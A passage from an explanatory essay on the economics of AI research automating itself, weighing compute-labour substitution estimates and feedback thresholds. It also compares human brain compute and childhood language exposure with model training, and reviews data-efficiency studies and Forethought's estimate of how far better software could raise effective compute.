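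where γ sets the weight of computing power. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, the value of extra labour varies enormously:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

The first row is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the job not sped up. Research effort has an upper limit for any σ below 1, and automated research would speed up without limit only if φ alone exceeded 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would already have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

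They tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs can replace each other, the companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that computing power per researcher rises sixfold when wages double relative to the price of computing power.

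The second version of the model leads to the opposite conclusion. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current models, so research depends on how many experiments of that size a company can afford. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because companies use them to train more capable models and the experiments have to keep up with those models. Each experiment has become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate for σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

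Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. An error in that ratio wouldn't distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but there is little reason to think it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

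The Transformer supports the second version, because its advantage grows with scale and a team that ran only small experiments could have missed most of it. But the Muon optimiser came from work on the speedrun's tiny model and still works in very large ones. AI systems that do research might also become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which would let them make more progress with each chip.

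In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, two human researchers spent a week on an open question, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

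Experiments also take time. If testing each idea required a training run as long as the first stage of Beam's, a team could complete at most 16 such runs a year, one after another.

### How strong the feedback is today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, avoids having to estimate σ. It asks how much each improvement in AI actually adds to research, whatever the bottlenecks. The feedback sustains itself if

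**return to research × effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1**

Each of the three factors is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first comes from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency has risen about threefold a year, and so have the staff and computing power that went into research, so the return is about 1. The third is about 6.5 and comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for comparing models across many tests.

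The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point gain on the index, such as the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To see how today's models compare, the paper uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly 12-fold gain.

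The 9% is probably too high. Besides the doubts about self-reported productivity, the figure covers only human labour, which is just one part of research. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches that share, the 9% falls to 3%.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 7%. Combining this threshold with the unadjusted 9% would imply that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. Most combinations of these figures imply that it hasn't, but the margin is small enough that a few better models could change the answer. Cunningham's team expects the middle factor to rise and does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

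AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others, which would produce a burst of progress that then stalls. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI doesn't improve soon take up nearly all of the training time. Some parts also have little room for improvement. The paper's example is a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. Kernels are easy to time and check, so they suit quick progress by AI, but this makes them a poor guide to progress in general.

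*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes two ways better technology can help. It can let the same chips do more research, and it can shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The second matters because a few remaining human tasks could delay all the others. But the model explicitly excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion.

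In a 2025 report for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that once AI research is fully automated, there is about a 60% chance that it will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into one.

In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

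AI companies could narrow the range by publishing more data. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could have started near zero. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much any company spends running AI systems for research.

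## The human brain as evidence of room for large gains

Automated research can make training a thousand times faster only if there are algorithms a thousand times better than today's. The human brain is the usual evidence that such algorithms are possible. One argument is about how fast a silicon mind could think, and the other is about how little computing and data a person needs to learn.

### Neurons and transistors

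A neuron, the brain's signalling cell, fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, argued that physics allows a brain that thinks a million times as fast as ours, completing a year of thought in about 31 seconds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compared a neuron's 200 firings a second with a processor's two billion cycles, a ratio of ten million.

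Both figures compare single switching events, but a useful step of computation takes many of them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed 9 microseconds of unavoidable delay for each matrix multiplication in a large network. A neuron that fires 200 times a second fires once every 5 milliseconds. If one matrix multiplication does the work of one round of firing, the chip is about 560 times faster, not ten million times.

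The brain also makes up for its slow parts with at least 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) that work at the same time. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance. An H100 chip peaks at almost exactly that rate in dense 16-bit arithmetic. So a mind on one H100 would think at roughly human speed, if the software existed and the chip's memory could keep up. Thinking a million times faster would take a million H100s, which draw 700 megawatts, and they would all have to work on one train of thought without waiting for each other.

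Language models give a more direct comparison. The model with 50 billion one-byte parameters discussed earlier needs 14.7 milliseconds per token on an H100 when it serves one user. At about three quarters of a word per token, it writes 51 words a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second, so the model is 20 times as fast. Its advantage in reading is much larger, because it can process all the words of a text in parallel. At the chip's peak speed it would read 15,000 words a second, almost 4,000 times as fast as a person who reads 240 words a minute.

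To write a million times faster than people speak, a model would have to produce a token every 0.3 microseconds. A GPU can't finish even one small matrix multiplication in that time. Words per second are only a rough measure of thinking speed, since a model that writes 20 times as fast but needs 20 times as many words takes just as long to solve a problem.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what physics permits rather than what GPUs do, so this doesn't refute it. But his argument concerns running a mind, and in training, where chips can process millions of tokens at once, machines already get through data far faster than people do. Beam's first stage processed 12.6 million tokens a second. At that rate, it would take 11 seconds to read as many words as a child hears in 13 years, but a network learns very little from those 11 seconds.

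### The computing in a human lifetime

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. In the one he trusts most, he estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and he allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also scales up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and treats the result as weak support for that range.

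He based his upper limit on the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's bound is enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. On the central estimate, a lifetime of learning therefore takes

**10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

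Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which is 500 times a brain estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. The size of the gap depends almost entirely on the choice of brain estimate.

| Brain's computing speed (FLOP per second) | Computing in 10⁹ seconds (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute relative to a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
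| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 as much |

At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the brain is only slightly more efficient than Grok 4, and in the last row it is far less efficient. The comparison also depends on the choice of model, since the first stage of Beam's training used only about three times the central estimate for the brain's compute over a lifetime.

Carlsmith describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. They are also estimates of how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and the most efficient method could need much less.

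### The words a child hears

The gap in data is larger and better established. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. Beam's first stage used 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 18 trillion words, which is 180,000 times as many.

The two gaps are connected. On the central estimate, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per word the child hears. Beam's training used 1.8 × 10¹¹ per word, about 22,000 times fewer. Most of the brain's activity is for things other than language, such as seeing and moving, but the comparison suggests that a learner can use less data if it does more computation on each piece.

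### Whether the comparison is fair

A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a neural network starts from random parameters. One can argue that this evolutionary search should count toward the child's total training. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) recounts Noam Chomsky's related argument that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out.

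The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Genes can specify how the brain learns and give it some useful tendencies, but they can't encode what an adult knows. This only partly answers the objection, because a good way of learning is what developers are looking for. The size of the genome suggests that a good learning method could fit in a short program, but such a program can still be very hard to find.

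Children also learn from more than words. Bazin and colleagues note that parents gesture and draw attention to visible objects as they speak, so a child probably learns more from a word spoken by a parent than from one on television. However, children born blind also learn to speak, so sight can't explain the entire gap. This objection also doesn't affect the compute comparison, because Carlsmith's estimate covers the whole brain, including the parts used for vision.

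The most serious objection is that language models learn far more facts than any person. A model that had to know only what a 13-year-old knows might need much less text. But models don't absorb facts efficiently either. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found that letting trained models look things up in standard pre-training data while they answered questions on the MMLU exam helped as much as about five times more training compute. If pre-training had extracted everything useful from such text, looking it up again would have helped little.

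### Training on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, teams train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters. The original training text came from conversations, film subtitles, children's books, Wikipedia and similar sources.

Warstadt and colleagues report that the first year's winning models outperformed Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the contest's tests. Taken at face value, that is a more than 10,000-fold reduction in the data needed, which would close most of the gap with children.

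The tests are narrow, though. The best-known one, BLiMP, measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in one point of grammar. The winners were also masked models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Bazin and colleagues object that such models cannot generate sentences, which a model of human language should be able to do. They also find that models trained on child-sized data generally score below people on tests of grammar, and that using more realistic child data has mixed effects.

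Repetition gives the models another advantage. The first two contests set no limit on the number of passes through the data, while a child hears each sentence once. Warstadt and colleagues defend the repeated passes by noting that people replay memories, but Bazin and colleagues consider the comparison unjustified.

The 2026 contest has stricter rules, which Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Models in the smaller category may be trained on 10 million words of distinct text, and on 100 million words in total, counting repeats. On 8 September their model led that category with 42.25 points, an average over nine measures. They credit the work to an autonomous AI research system, whose second model beat its first by 0.23 points.

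The ten entries compared scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. So models trained on this little text learn some grammar and almost no physical common sense.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the BabyLM contest limits the number of training words and the number of passes over them, but not FLOP. A better BabyLM score therefore doesn't imply faster training.

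### Buying data efficiency with compute

AI companies have a practical reason to care about this. The supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pre-training grows fourfold, according to the figures in Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Their study asks how good a model can get with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. It measures data efficiency as

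**data efficiency = D′ / D**

where D is the amount of data the new method used and D′ is the amount the standard method would need for the same loss. This is the compute-equivalent gain with data in place of compute.

Simply repeating the data and enlarging the model helps only until the network starts to memorise the text and its loss on new text rises. Kim's team counteracted this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. They estimated that the stronger weight decay would give infinitely large models a 2.29-fold gain in data efficiency.

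The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached a 3.75-fold gain. The paper's headline figure of 5.17-fold is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the team distilled eight models into one and kept 83% of the benefit.

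They also report a 17.5-fold gain from training an existing language model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models scored 40.6% on average after 4 billion tokens, compared with 39.2% for the usual method after 73 billion. The baseline was rather weak, because it used another paper's settings. Smaller batches alone raised the usual method's score after 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, but the 73-billion-token run didn't use them.

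*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to rewrite each document 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the training data gave a 1.48-fold gain. A second method, which split each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next, gave a 1.80-fold gain. The model that generated the added text, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. Kim, Kotha and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain all of the gain, but they didn't have the resources to train their own generator from scratch.

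Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain for a model trained from scratch, in *q0*. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens for a total of 960 passes. During training they saved many versions of the model, taught each new version partly from the previous one, and combined the predictions of the most useful ones.

| Method | Unique data | Gain in data efficiency |
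|---|---|---|
| Rewritten documents (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million tokens | 1.48× to 1.80× |
| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million tokens | 3.75× |
| The same, extrapolated to infinite compute | 200 million tokens | 5.17× |
| Further training on mathematics (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 4 billion tokens | 17.5× |
| Many saved versions (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9× on loss, 16× on three tests |

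The studies use different baselines, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Mandal's team measured its gain against nanochat, a small public training program. An ordinary ensemble already achieved about a 10-fold gain over nanochat, and the new method added roughly another 30%.

A 12.9-fold gain is tiny next to a gap of 180,000, and it takes a lot of compute. The 960 passes process 96 billion tokens in total. If the standard method could reach the same loss in one pass over 12.9 times as much data, with a model of the same size, it would process only 1.29 billion tokens. The data-efficient method would then take about 74 times as much arithmetic, so it would raise C in the training-time identity.

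These methods won't close the rest of the gap, even with more compute. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested repetition and paraphrasing on models with up to 600 million parameters in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, and found that the benefit levels off as the extra data accumulates.

### Forethought's trillionfold estimate

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold.

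The first is the gap between AI and the brain, estimated at five orders of magnitude by assuming 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime and 10²⁹ for GPT-6. The GPT-6 figure came from assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The second part of the estimate is how far a learner could surpass the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, their study material could be much better, and brains evolved under biological constraints. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that these factors together leave room for a gain of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the five orders of magnitude from the first part gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

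The first part now looks too large. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, reportedly using more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. At the dense 8-bit rate and 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about 16 years to perform 10²⁹ operations. Starting from Grok 4 instead reduces the first part from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint of the total from 12 (a trillionfold) to 9.7 (about five billionfold). No measurement supports the second part, because nobody has observed a learner more efficient than the brain.

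The full estimate of 12 orders of magnitude would reduce a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 100 seconds. Spread over Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, that is about 4,200 operations per token, far too few for a large network to process the text even once. A model could be trained with so little compute only if it used much less text, and it would then have to acquire facts some other way. Forethought calls its essay a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in the conclusions.

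### Why the brain gives no date

Carlsmith writes that even if his estimates are right, they don't imply that AI systems as capable as the brain will arrive soon, because the right software may be very hard to create. Similarly, birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have used them to predict the year of the first aeroplane.

The record so far supports him. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts drew on Carlsmith's work, objected to basing estimates of training compute on a human lifetime. Even if machines typically needed about a thousand times as much compute as a person, she argued, such estimates would imply a substantial chance that someone could have trained a transformative AI system with less than the 10²³ FLOP of AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, which quotes this objection, starts from the premise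 that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network. In that case the hardware may have been sufficient for years while the algorithm was missing. Another possible explanation for the absence of such a system is that the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith thinks.

Having the algorithm might not make training instant either. A person learns from events in order, and later lessons build on earlier ones. If a machine had to do the same and ran 560 times faster than neurons, 32 years of experience would take three weeks. The experience would also have to come from recordings or a fast simulator, because the physical world can't speed up.

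More compute makes the search easier. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a company can perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so it could test more than 1,200 ideas a year at the scale of a human lifetime. This is a good reason to think a discovery is more likely now than in 2019, but nobody knows how many ideas researchers would have to try.
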